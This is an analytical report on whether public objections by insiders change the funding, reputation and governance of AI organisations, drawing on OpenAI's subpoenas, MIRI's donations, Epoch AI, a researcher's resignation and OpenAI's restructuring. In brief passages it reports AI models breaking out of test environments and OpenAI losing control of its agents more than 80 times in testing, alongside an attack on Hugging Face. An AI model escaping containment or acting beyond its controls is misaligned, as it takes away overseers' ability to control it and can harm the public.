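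Kwon explained OpenAI's reasons for the subpoenas in two public statements. He said that Musk was trying to damage the company for his own financial benefit, and that Encode was among the first outside groups to file a brief supporting Musk's case. According to Kwon, OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was funding or coordinating with its critics. He called the subpoenas routine and said that the deputy was a part-time process server who had phoned ahead. He denied that OpenAI was using the subpoenas to fight regulation.

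OpenAI published the nine requests it had made to Encode, and some of them fit this explanation. Request 4 was about donations from Musk, a reasonable subject in a dispute with him. Request 5 was for the identity of every funder, and request 7 was for all documents about SB 53, which Encode was supporting in the California legislature at the time. Kwon said in defence that lawyers routinely ask for "all" documents and then negotiate. But Calvin said that OpenAI never replied to Encode's written objection, which would mean that nobody negotiated request 7 down.

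Michael Page, a former litigator and former OpenAI employee, gave the most detailed rebuttal, which Mowshowitz reproduces. Page accepted that OpenAI had a right to relevant evidence, since it was accusing Musk of harassment in the same case. But he said that Encode had already disclosed funding information in its brief, and that three of the other groups had filed no brief. He said the groups had in common their campaigning against the restructuring. Page is not neutral, since he disclosed having worked with several of them on the open letter to the attorneys general, but anyone can check who filed a brief.

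A judge had already limited OpenAI's wider search for evidence. According to Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*, a magistrate ruled in August 2025 that further inquiries into Musk's offer to buy the company, and into any part Meta played in it, had to wait. The ruling did not concern the nonprofits' files.

Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, objected under his own name. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so. Achiam agreed that Musk was out to get OpenAI, but thought that power goes wrong through many small, borderline choices that nobody challenges. He compared the episode with the exit agreements, where he felt the company had recognised its mistake and corrected it.

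In his statements, Kwon did not admit that OpenAI's lawyers had overstepped. Mowshowitz thought that the company would have lost far less trust if it had admitted this. The journalist Timothy Lee, whom Mowshowitz quotes, found it plausible that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and not supervised them closely. That would be a kinder explanation than deliberate intimidation, but the harm to the nonprofits was the same. Tyler Johnston's small watchdog group, the Midas Project, received a subpoena although it had not filed a brief. He said that insurers later refused to cover the group because of the publicity.

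The subpoenas also affected insiders who had tried to be discreet. OpenAI asked Calvin for his private messages with its former employees, and Johnston said complying would have meant listing every former employee his group had talked to about the restructuring. Some of them may have approached a nonprofit because they didn't want to go public. Encode refused to hand over its private communications, and Kwon later said the deadline for gathering evidence had passed with most of OpenAI's questions unanswered.

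## Whether public disputes change donations and reputation

An insider's public objection puts pressure on an organisation only if somebody acts on it. A donor might give less, a recruit might turn down a job, or a customer might leave. An objection can get a lot of attention without changing anyone's opinion, and people who think less of an organisation may still give it money. Claims about attention, opinion and behaviour therefore need separate evidence, and there is far more evidence about attention than about the other two.

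### What would count as evidence

Comparing an organisation's donations before and after a dispute is a start but can be very misleading. Suppose a former employee attacks an evaluator's ties to an AI company, and the evaluator's donations fall from $10 million a year to $9 million. If donations to similar evaluators with no dispute rose from $10 million to $12 million over the same period, the attack may have cost the evaluator $3 million, not $1 million. If donations to the others fell to $8 million, the attack may have cost it nothing. Comparing evaluators this way only works if their donations would have changed by similar amounts without the dispute.

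The comparison is hard to make in AI safety because few organisations resemble one another and one grant can cover several years. Funding has also grown very fast. Coefficient Giving expects to commit about six times as much in 2026 as it did in 2024, so an organisation could harm itself and still receive a record amount.

Donations vary with the time of year, so a fall after a public dispute may have another cause. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) held a fundraiser in December 2025. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that 71% of the money from individual donors arrived on or after Christmas Day, and almost a third on 31 December. If a former employee had published a letter denouncing MIRI on New Year's Day, a chart of daily donations would have made it look as if the letter had caused a steep fall. MIRI also thinks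 that a fall in cryptocurrency prices may have reduced giving that winter, which someone could easily mistake for the effect of a dispute.

### What scandals have cost other charities

The Wounded Warrior Project, an American veterans' charity, is the charity case that most resembles an insider's objection. In January 2016, CBS News and the New York Times reported complaints from dozens of current and former employees that the charity spent lavishly on travel and staff events. The board dismissed the two top executives in March. The charity's income fell by more than a third over the next two years, while total American charitable giving rose.

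This case is about as close to the ideal comparison as a single case can be, and it suggests that former insiders can seriously harm a charity. But two national news organisations backed these insiders, and the accusation was that the charity wasted donors' money, which donors have an obvious reason to mind. The charity also relied on a very large number of small gifts.

In February 2018 The Times reported that Oxfam staff in Haiti had paid for sex while working there after the 2010 earthquake. Within about two weeks, the chief executive of Oxfam's British arm told members of Parliament that some 7,000 people had stopped their regular donations. Oxfam also agreed not to bid for new British government money for a time. Yet its total income in the following financial year was about the same as before, at a little over £400 million. Much of that came from institutional grants and shops, which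 presumably limited the effect of losing individual donors.

Experiments suggest that misconduct damages charities' reputations. In *The Moral Disillusionment Model of Organizational Transgressions*, Hornsey, Chapman and colleagues (2021) found that unethical conduct reduced people's willingness to support an organisation more if it was a nonprofit than if it was a business. This may be because people expect more of nonprofits to begin with. However, the experiments measured what people said they would do, and people who say they would stop giving may not actually stop.

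Trust and giving are also only weakly correlated. Chapman, Hornsey and Gillespie (2021) pooled earlier studies in *To What Extent Is Trust a Prerequisite for Charitable Giving?* and found a correlation of around 0.2. Squaring that figure shows that variation in trust is associated with only about 4% of the variation in giving. A sharp fall in trust in a survey is therefore weak evidence that donations will also fall sharply.

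All of this research concerns misconduct. A disagreement about whether to accept a legal gift from a willing donor is much milder, and a donor may side with the organisation. If losses after a scandal are uneven, losses after a funding dispute should usually be smaller.

### One donor against 350

MIRI's finances show why lessons from charities with many small donors may not carry over. The figures below come from an ordinary fundraiser and two gifts that followed in early 2026, not from a dispute. The fundraiser was MIRI's first in six years and had a $6 million goal.

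| Source | Amount | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | $10.0m | 61% |
| One anonymous donor | $2.9m | 18% |
| About 350 donors to the fundraiser | $1.8m | 11% |
| Matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1.6m | 10% |

The fundraiser raised $3.4 million including the match, or 57% of its goal. Its 350 donors gave about $5,150 on average. At that rate, about 1,940 donors, five and a half times as many as MIRI had, would have to leave before it lost as much as it would have lost without Moskovitz's gift.

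This calculation slightly understates the small donors' contribution, because their gifts also unlocked the matching money. If each donor who left took a share of the match with them, the average loss would be about $9,700, and about 1,030 departures would add up to $10 million. The calculation is also a little unfair because it compares one month's donations with a gift that may last for years. Spread over three years, Moskovitz's $10 million is $3.3 million a year, or the gifts of about 650 average donors. MIRI doesn't have that many donors either. The number of departures needed is probably higher, since MIRI counts all its anonymous contributors to the fundraiser as one person, which makes the average gift look larger than it was.

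The 195 first-time donors gave about $3,500 each, compared with about $7,200 each for the 155 who had given before. If a dispute mainly deterred new donors, who have less reason to trust an organisation, it would have to deter about 2,850 of them for the lost donations to equal the one large gift.

A public objection to a large donor's influence could therefore make an organisation more dependent on that donor. If a former MIRI employee persuaded all 350 small donors that Moskovitz had too much influence, and they stopped giving in protest, MIRI would lose $3.4 million, including the matching funds. Moskovitz's share of its funding would rise from 61% to 78%.

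A single donor's change of mind would do three times as much damage. But an insider could try to persuade that donor with a private letter. Publicity is more useful when an organisation's income comes from many people, or when a journalist's questions might embarrass a large donor into acting.

### Epoch AI after its two disputes

Epoch AI had public disputes over FrontierMath in January 2025 and over the founding of Mechanize in April. It is therefore a good case for checking whether such disputes drive away large funders.

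Epoch's main funder, Coefficient, has continued to support it. Coefficient gave Epoch less than $10 million in total in 2022 and 2023, and $26 million in 2026, more than five times the earlier yearly average. Given how fast Coefficient's total spending has grown, this increase is roughly what one would expect if the disputes had not affected its giving.

The comparison is crude, because one large grant can distort a single year, and nobody outside Coefficient knows how much Epoch would have received without the controversy. It also can't show whether Epoch lost smaller donors. Epoch's apology over FrontierMath may have reassured a worried funder. Still, the Epoch case is evidence against the idea that a public dispute will usually make an AI safety organisation lose its largest funder.

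The two groups that resigned from the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition left because they learned who was funding it, not because an insider persuaded them that the funding was wrong. Leaving was also much easier for them than replacing a main funder would be for a nonprofit.

### Trust after the collapse of FTX

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, with billions of dollars of customers' money missing. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the largest funders of effective altruism and of work on AI risk. Rethink Priorities, a nonprofit within the movement, was running its regular survey of effective altruists at the time, so it could compare people who answered before the collapse with those who answered after it.

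Afterwards, satisfaction with the community was about half a point lower on a ten-point scale. In follow-up questions, about a third of respondents said they had lost substantial trust in the movement's leaders or public figures. People who answer a survey early may differ from those who answer late, but a fall of this kind is unsurprising. The wider public reacted much less, mainly because few people had heard of effective altruism.

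A bankruptcy and a fraud caused this loss of trust, so it is best seen as a rough upper limit on the effect of an insider's public objection. If the disgrace of a leading funder lowered satisfaction among its closest observers by half a point, a former employee's argument about a lawful grant would probably do less. We also can't learn from the collapse how donors respond to lost trust. FTX's own money disappeared at the same time, so the movement's income could have fallen even if trust in its leaders hadn't.

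### The reach of Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 got more attention than any earlier one in the field. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. On 8 September he wrote seven posts on X accusing both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He objected to the race itself, not to a funder or partner. His case can show how much attention an insider's objection may get, but a typical funding dispute will get much less.

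The posts passed 100 million views within about a day. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reported 169 million views on 13 September, and *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reported 173 million on 25 September. So only about 2% of the views came between those dates, although newspapers and politicians were still discussing the posts. These figures count how often X displayed the posts, not how many people read them.

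Other insiders had said similar things to much smaller audiences. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's team on long-term risks, got 6.1 million views for his resignation post in May 2024. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", which got about 1 million views in two days. Sharma and Coxon left Anthropic within seven months of each other, so neither the company's name nor an insider's alarm can explain the hundredfold difference between their audiences.

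Lichtenberg suggests that the public was more willing to listen in September. Opposition to data centres had become a majority view over the spring, and in July OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments. But Lichtenberg also describes how a belief can spread because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. An early burst of visibility, perhaps from X's algorithm, can start this process. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore no reason to think his warning is more credible than Sharma's.

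His willingness to give up shares is a better reason to think he meant it. In Axios' *Scoop*, he said he had been at Anthropic for four months and that staff had to stay for six before they owned any shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which he had criticised equally. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He feared it would do so under pressure, but this was a prediction, and he had no hidden document or broken rule to support it.

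Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately responded to the Associated Press, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. But *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

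Then Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." paddo points out that Amodei also published a plan to keep building. Agreement may be the safest answer a company can give to a warning this general, because it makes the company look candid and gives reporters no dispute to cover. A critic of a particular investor would be harder to agree with, because people would then ask why the company kept the investor's money.

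### What the polls can and can't show

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), published on 30 September, reports that 74% of American adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In an October survey by another pollster, 64% said AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). These results alone don't show that Coxon influenced public opinion.

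But much of the distrust was there before he resigned. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) described an August survey in which more than three in four young Americans did not trust Amodei to act responsibly with AI. That figure can't be compared directly with Quinnipiac's 74%, which covers all adults' view of the whole industry rather than young people's view of one man. Together they suggest that trust in AI companies was already too low to fall much further.

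Quinnipiac asked in March and again in late September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September 53% expected more harm, which Quinnipiac University Poll describes as little changed, even though the model break-outs and the resignation had both happened between the two polls. The question is an imperfect test, because Coxon warned about extinction, not daily life. On the more relevant question of what worried people most, 52% named humans using AI to do harm and only 33% named AI agents acting on their own, although a warning about the latter had drawn 100 million views three weeks earlier.

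Johnston reports that polling by Blue Rose Research suggested AI's prominence in the public's mind rose more in one week than it had over the previous year. This increase in attention is compatible with Quinnipiac's result, because people can think about AI far more often without thinking worse of it, particularly if most of them were already worried.

### Jobs, sales and shares

There is hardly any public evidence on whether people acted on Coxon's warning. No one, including Anthropic, seems to have published figures on applications, resignations or cancelled subscriptions that would allow comparison before and after September. Unhappy customers also had no obvious alternative, because Coxon accused Anthropic's main competitor of the same thing. Donors who dislike one evaluator's funding have more choice, at least in principle.

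Judging by the size of Anthropic's share sale in November, the criticism did not visibly deter investors. It was still continuing that week, when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* ran the headline "Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public". Coxon's departure may have lowered the price of the shares, but it could also have raised it, because some investors may see a warning that a company will soon build systems able to "revolutionize any field overnight" as a reason to buy.

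### The backlash

Coxon's critics mostly attacked his connections. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) accepted that Coxon's fears seemed heartfelt, but argued in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that Coxon had belonged to an organised movement before he joined either company and that its members had orchestrated the publicity. On the conservative site RedState, Smith (2026) reported in *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* that a public relations firm had been involved, although Coxon had denied having outside help. It would be ordinary for the firm to have arranged interviews once the posts had spread. But if it helped to plan the posts and Coxon denied it, readers have a reason to trust him less, though not a reason to think AI is safer.

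The critics may also have had help. Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts from dozens of accounts and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". Posts using each line spiked right after the resignation. Many of the busiest accounts had links to the White House, the AI industry or its political groups, including Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president helps fund. Others had no known ties to the industry.

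Tyler Johnston is not a neutral observer, because he runs the Midas Project, the watchdog that OpenAI subpoenaed. He also searched for accounts that were pushing these arguments and then looked at who owned them, which can show that people with industry links took part but not that the backlash would have been small without them. A later investigation, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, found that more than 80 influencers had probably received money to share industry-friendly articles, some of which attacked "AI doomers". The payments had gone on for more than a year, so they can't have begun as a response to Coxon.

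One of the targets was METR, which Coxon had not criticised. Johnston thinks this had more to do with an essay Amodei published soon after the resignation, which called for companies to pace AI development. Either way, the attention a former insider drew to Anthropic spread to an evaluator with very different funding, and to effective altruists in general. The White House shared a Pentagon account's post that called for "Americanism, not effective altruism". This is the best support so far for the worry that a public objection can hurt a small field as well as its intended target.

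Nobody yet knows whether the backlash has cost safety organisations any money. METR secured its latest funding commitments before the backlash began. Groups that depend on individual donors may not know until January, if their supporters wait until the last week of the year to give, as MIRI's did.

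## Whether public disputes change governance

Governance here means who controls an organisation, what binds its leaders, and who can enforce those limits, so an apology counts only if it changes one of these. Changes in governance leave better records than lost donations do, such as contracts and letters to regulators. Donors seldom explain why they stop giving, which makes it hard to trace a lost donation to a dispute.

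An objection probably influenced a change in governance if four things are true:

1. The change came after the objection.
2. It matches what the objectors asked for.
3. Documents or testimony link the two.
4. No other pressure explains the change better.

The fourth condition, that the change would not have happened without the public objection, is usually the hardest to meet. Suppose a former employee publicly asks an evaluator to put an outsider on its board, and the evaluator does so a month later. If its largest donor had privately made the same request a year earlier, the public objection may have added nothing.

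OpenAI's restructuring is the best case for applying this test, because control of a very valuable company was at stake and the company, its critics and its regulators all published documents.

### From the December plan to the May reversal

On 27 December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the business. Within a day, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, warned of "red flags". He worried that a well-funded nonprofit would leave the company too free to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). The former employees' court brief and open letter followed in April 2025. On 5 May, 12 days after the letter, OpenAI said that the nonprofit would stay in control.

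The timing is consistent with the letter having had an influence, but also with the attorneys general acting on their own investigations. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review on 9 October 2024, more than six months before the letter, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in October 2025 that the state's investigation had lasted a year and a half, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Bonta was also under pressure from outsiders such as Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who wanted the state to investigate how much a for-profit OpenAI should pay for control, as The Markup (2025) reported in January.

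OpenAI and Delaware both credit the attorneys general. OpenAI (2025) said it made the decision "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking with the two offices. The Delaware Department of Justice said OpenAI changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Neither mentioned former employees. OpenAI may have counted them among the civic leaders, but ten days later it used a similar phrase for the nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders who had petitioned Bonta on 9 April.

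In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), its lawyers quoted the former employees' brief, which described nonprofit control as a "fundamental safeguard", to defend the structure OpenAI had adopted in 2019. The brief was evidently useful to OpenAI once it had decided to keep nonprofit control, but this doesn't show that the brief led to the decision.

In Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose*, the letter's organisers argued that the mission would still play a much weaker role under the May plan than before, and asked again for a legally enforceable duty to put it first. Under that plan, the company's directors would have balanced the mission against shareholders' interests in everything they did. The final terms were stricter, so the organisers' second letter, sent on 12 May, also came before a change in the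 direction they wanted.

### What the attorneys general secured

OpenAI signed an agreement with California on 27 October 2025, and Delaware announced the next day that it would not object to the restructuring. The table compares the April letter's requests with the outcome. It draws on the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), in which the letter's organisers assessed the result.

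| What the letter asked for | What OpenAI agreed to |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit keeps control | It alone appoints the company's directors, it can dismiss them, and its safety committee can halt a release |
| Profit comes second to the mission | Only in decisions about safety and security |
| Attorneys general, directors and parties with a special interest can enforce the mission | The attorneys general can, within the nonprofit's remaining powers |
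| OpenAI keeps its promise to stop competing with a safer project and assist it | The company adopts the charter containing the promise, but not in its certificate of incorporation |
| Most directors have no personal interest in the company | Most are independent, in the judgement of the company's own board |
| The nonprofit's board has its own staff and budget | It can call on the company's staff and research without paying |
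| Investors' profits stay capped | No |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | No |
| Directors who undermined the board's decision lose their seats | No |

OpenAI granted six of the nine requests in part and none in full. The nonprofit used to manage the whole business but now mainly appoints directors and oversees safety. Shareholders can also dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. Still, almost every difference between the December plan and the outcome is a move towards the letter's requests.

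The charter is the match that most suggests the letter had influence. The former employees had stressed the promise to stop competing, and according to Not For Private Gain, a lawyer in Jennings's office later told the Financial Times that the charter "was important to us" and was one of the key concessions. But the charter had been public for years, and a careful regulator could have thought of it without the letter. The Delaware Department of Justice says Jennings focused from the start on the priority of safety, nonprofit control and a fair deal for the nonprofit. The office wrote that account afterwards and had reason to take credit, but if the account is accurate, Jennings already wanted most of what the letter asked for.

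The nonprofit also received a larger stake than expected. In January 2025 the press reported a figure of about $30 billion, which was between 9% and 19% of OpenAI, depending on the valuation used. The nonprofit ended up with 26%, worth $130 billion. Part of the increase came from OpenAI's rising value. At the later valuation of $500 billion, 9–19% would have been worth $45–95 billion, so the larger share added $35–85 billion.

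The former employees can't claim much credit for that, because they had argued that no price could make up for losing control. As Goldman reported at the time, it was the coalition of Californian nonprofits that concentrated on fair value. The nonprofit will get further shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed when it should be cautious.

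### Other pressures on OpenAI

The main rival explanation for the May reversal is the $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets that Elon Musk led in February 2025. Later that month, two months before the open letter, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting powers for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover. The nonprofit's eventual power over directors looks a lot like those powers. Keeping the nonprofit in control also gave OpenAI a convenient answer to the bid. Its lawyers told Bonta that, because control was not changing, Musk's offer was irrelevant to what the nonprofit should receive.

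Nonprofits also organised, and the Eyes on OpenAI coalition grew to more than 60 organisations, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). The April petitioners asked Bonta to move OpenAI's charitable assets to independent charities. OpenAI's lawyers wrote a 13-page reply, which suggests they took the petition seriously. By the time OpenAI backed down, its critics included regulators, safety advocates and competitors, according to Fortune (2025).

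Investors, however, were pushing OpenAI to become a more conventional company. A $6.6 billion funding round in late 2024 would have turned into debt if OpenAI had failed to convert, according to *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*. OpenAI also needed to restructure by the end of 2025 to receive all of SoftBank's money. These terms were part of OpenAI's reason for wanting to end nonprofit control, so they can't explain why OpenAI kept it. But they helped the attorneys general, because a long court fight could have cost OpenAI billions of dollars even if it had won.

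The former employees' objections therefore pass the test of timing and partly pass the test of matching. The documentary evidence linking them to the outcome is weak, and there are at least two good rival explanations. Jennings and Bonta would probably have insisted on some form of nonprofit control even without the objections. The former employees may have influenced the details, particularly the charter and the rule that directors consider only the mission in safety decisions. Internal records from either attorney general's office could settle this, but neither office has published any that do.

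### Enforcement in 2026

California's agreement has no end date, and either side can take a dispute about it to a court in San Francisco. OpenAI must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to giving up control of the company or changing its mission, and the nonprofit pays for any experts the office hires to review the proposal. Members of the nonprofit's board must be available to meet the office twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter. These terms give the office more regular contact with OpenAI than it had before.

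The agreement does less about the people in charge. It required OpenAI to have a second nonprofit director who doesn't also sit on the company's board. OpenAI met this condition in September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, by appointing Paul Christiano. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile review that appeared a year after the agreement, the other nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards. They must therefore supervise themselves. *OpenAI Report Card* also says the agreement requires the nonprofit to staff its safety committee properly, but the agreement's text contains no such requirement.

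Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that nonprofit control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Ebrahim argues that the nonprofit gave up nearly three-quarters of its control by keeping only about a quarter of the shares. He is mistaken, because its power to appoint directors doesn't depend on how many shares it owns. Weissman's objection is better, though an unused power can still influence people who expect its owner to use it. There will be a clearer test if the safety committee ever wants to stop a release that the company badly wants to make.

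A jury rejected Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The suit could still have influenced OpenAI in 2025, when the company couldn't know how the case would end. By June 2026, OpenAI had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and 42 state attorneys general were investigating its record on user safety, data and child protection (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*).

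Bonta later sued both the nonprofit and the company over the attack on Hugging Face. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted messages. If these allegations are right, the regular meetings have not given Bonta's office the information it wants. Bonta brought the case under unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to any business in California.

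The complaint quotes a warning by current and former OpenAI employees about losing control of AI. This links insiders' public statements to a regulator's action more directly than anything in the restructuring documents does. It also makes the former employees' absence from those documents slightly stronger evidence that they didn't influence the restructuring, though regulators don't usually list their influences in a press release.

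### Disputes without a regulator

Access Now's resignation from the Partnership on AI in 2020 is weak evidence that public disputes change governance. The Partnership later promised to consult its partners, which loosely matches Access Now's complaint, but no public source links the promise to the resignation or suggests that nonprofits gained votes or any way to enforce the promise.

Ben Hoffman criticised Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board, and Holden Karnofsky gave up the seat four years later. Only the order of events suggests that the criticism contributed to his departure, which his wife's role at Anthropic explains well enough.

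Caitlin Kalinowski's resignation over the Pentagon agreement can't have led OpenAI to tighten the contract's wording on surveillance, because the company made that change five days before she announced her resignation. Complaints inside the company might have contributed to the new wording. A new procedure for approving such contracts would have met her main complaint, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced one.

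When Zoë Hitzig resigned over advertising in ChatGPT, she proposed an independent board whose decisions would bind OpenAI, which would have been a real change in governance. There is no sign that OpenAI has adopted the proposal, although less than a year has passed.

The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements is much stronger evidence that insiders' public objections can work. Within days of the press coverage, OpenAI released most former staff from the agreements, which was close to what critics wanted. It would probably not have moved so quickly without the publicity. This is a borderline example of a change in governance, because it freed people to criticise OpenAI's leaders but gave no one power over them.

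Epoch AI also changed a rule after insiders objected. It responded to their complaints about FrontierMath by promising disclosure to future contributors. The promise addressed what they had complained about, and no other pressure explains it better. But Epoch's leaders made the rule themselves and could drop it, so only fear of another embarrassment holds them to it.

### Why the results differ

Four things may have helped the objectors to the restructuring. Jennings and Bonta could go to court to block it. OpenAI had a deadline, so delay was expensive. The former employees asked for particular safeguards, which a regulator's lawyers could turn into clauses. They also acted with law professors, Nobel laureates and nonprofits, which made them harder to dismiss as disgruntled or self-interested. When OpenAI pointed out that some former employees worked at Anthropic, the letter's organisers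 could reply that none of the former OpenAI employees who signed it did, a point Goldman added to the article.

| Dispute | Regulator could block the choice | Deadline | Specific demand | Several critics | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's restructuring | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The nonprofit kept some control |
| OpenAI's exit agreements | No | No | Yes | Yes | OpenAI released most former staff |
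| Epoch AI and FrontierMath | No | No | Yes | Yes | Epoch adopted a disclosure rule |
| ChatGPT advertising | No | No | Yes | No | No known change |
| OpenAI's board seat | No | No | Yes | No | No change due to the criticism |
| Partnership on AI | No | No | Partly | No | No known change |
| Pentagon agreement | No | No | Partly | Yes | No known change after the resignation |

Several critics with a specific demand may be able to embarrass an organisation into a modest change, but they may need a regulator, and preferably a deadline, to affect who controls it. Seven cases can't establish this hypothesis. Some of the table's entries are judgement calls, and only one dispute involved a regulator, so the table can't separate the regulator's effect from the deadline's.

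Some cases count against a stronger version of the hypothesis, that the four features together are enough. The nonprofits that petitioned Bonta had the same regulator and deadline as the former employees, a specific demand and many allies, but Bonta still left the charitable assets with OpenAI's own nonprofit. The former employees also failed to preserve the cap on investors' profits or the nonprofit's claim to AGI.

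Organisations may give way when they have little to lose, which would explain the pattern just as well. Epoch lost little by promising to disclose its funders, and OpenAI lost little by giving up a clause that it says it never enforced. Even keeping nonprofit control may have required little sacrifice, since the May reversal didn't seem to trouble SoftBank much. The former employees' demands on the profit cap and the ownership of AGI could have cost investors far more, and they got neither.

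But regulators can impose expensive conditions. When the Californian health insurer Health Net became a for-profit company in 1992, regulators made it give 80% of its equity to a separate foundation, as Ebrahim points out. Bonta and Jennings may have thought they couldn't get as much from OpenAI, or they may have had other aims. In the first commitment of its agreement with California, OpenAI promises to keep its headquarters in the state, which the former employees' letter had not asked for.
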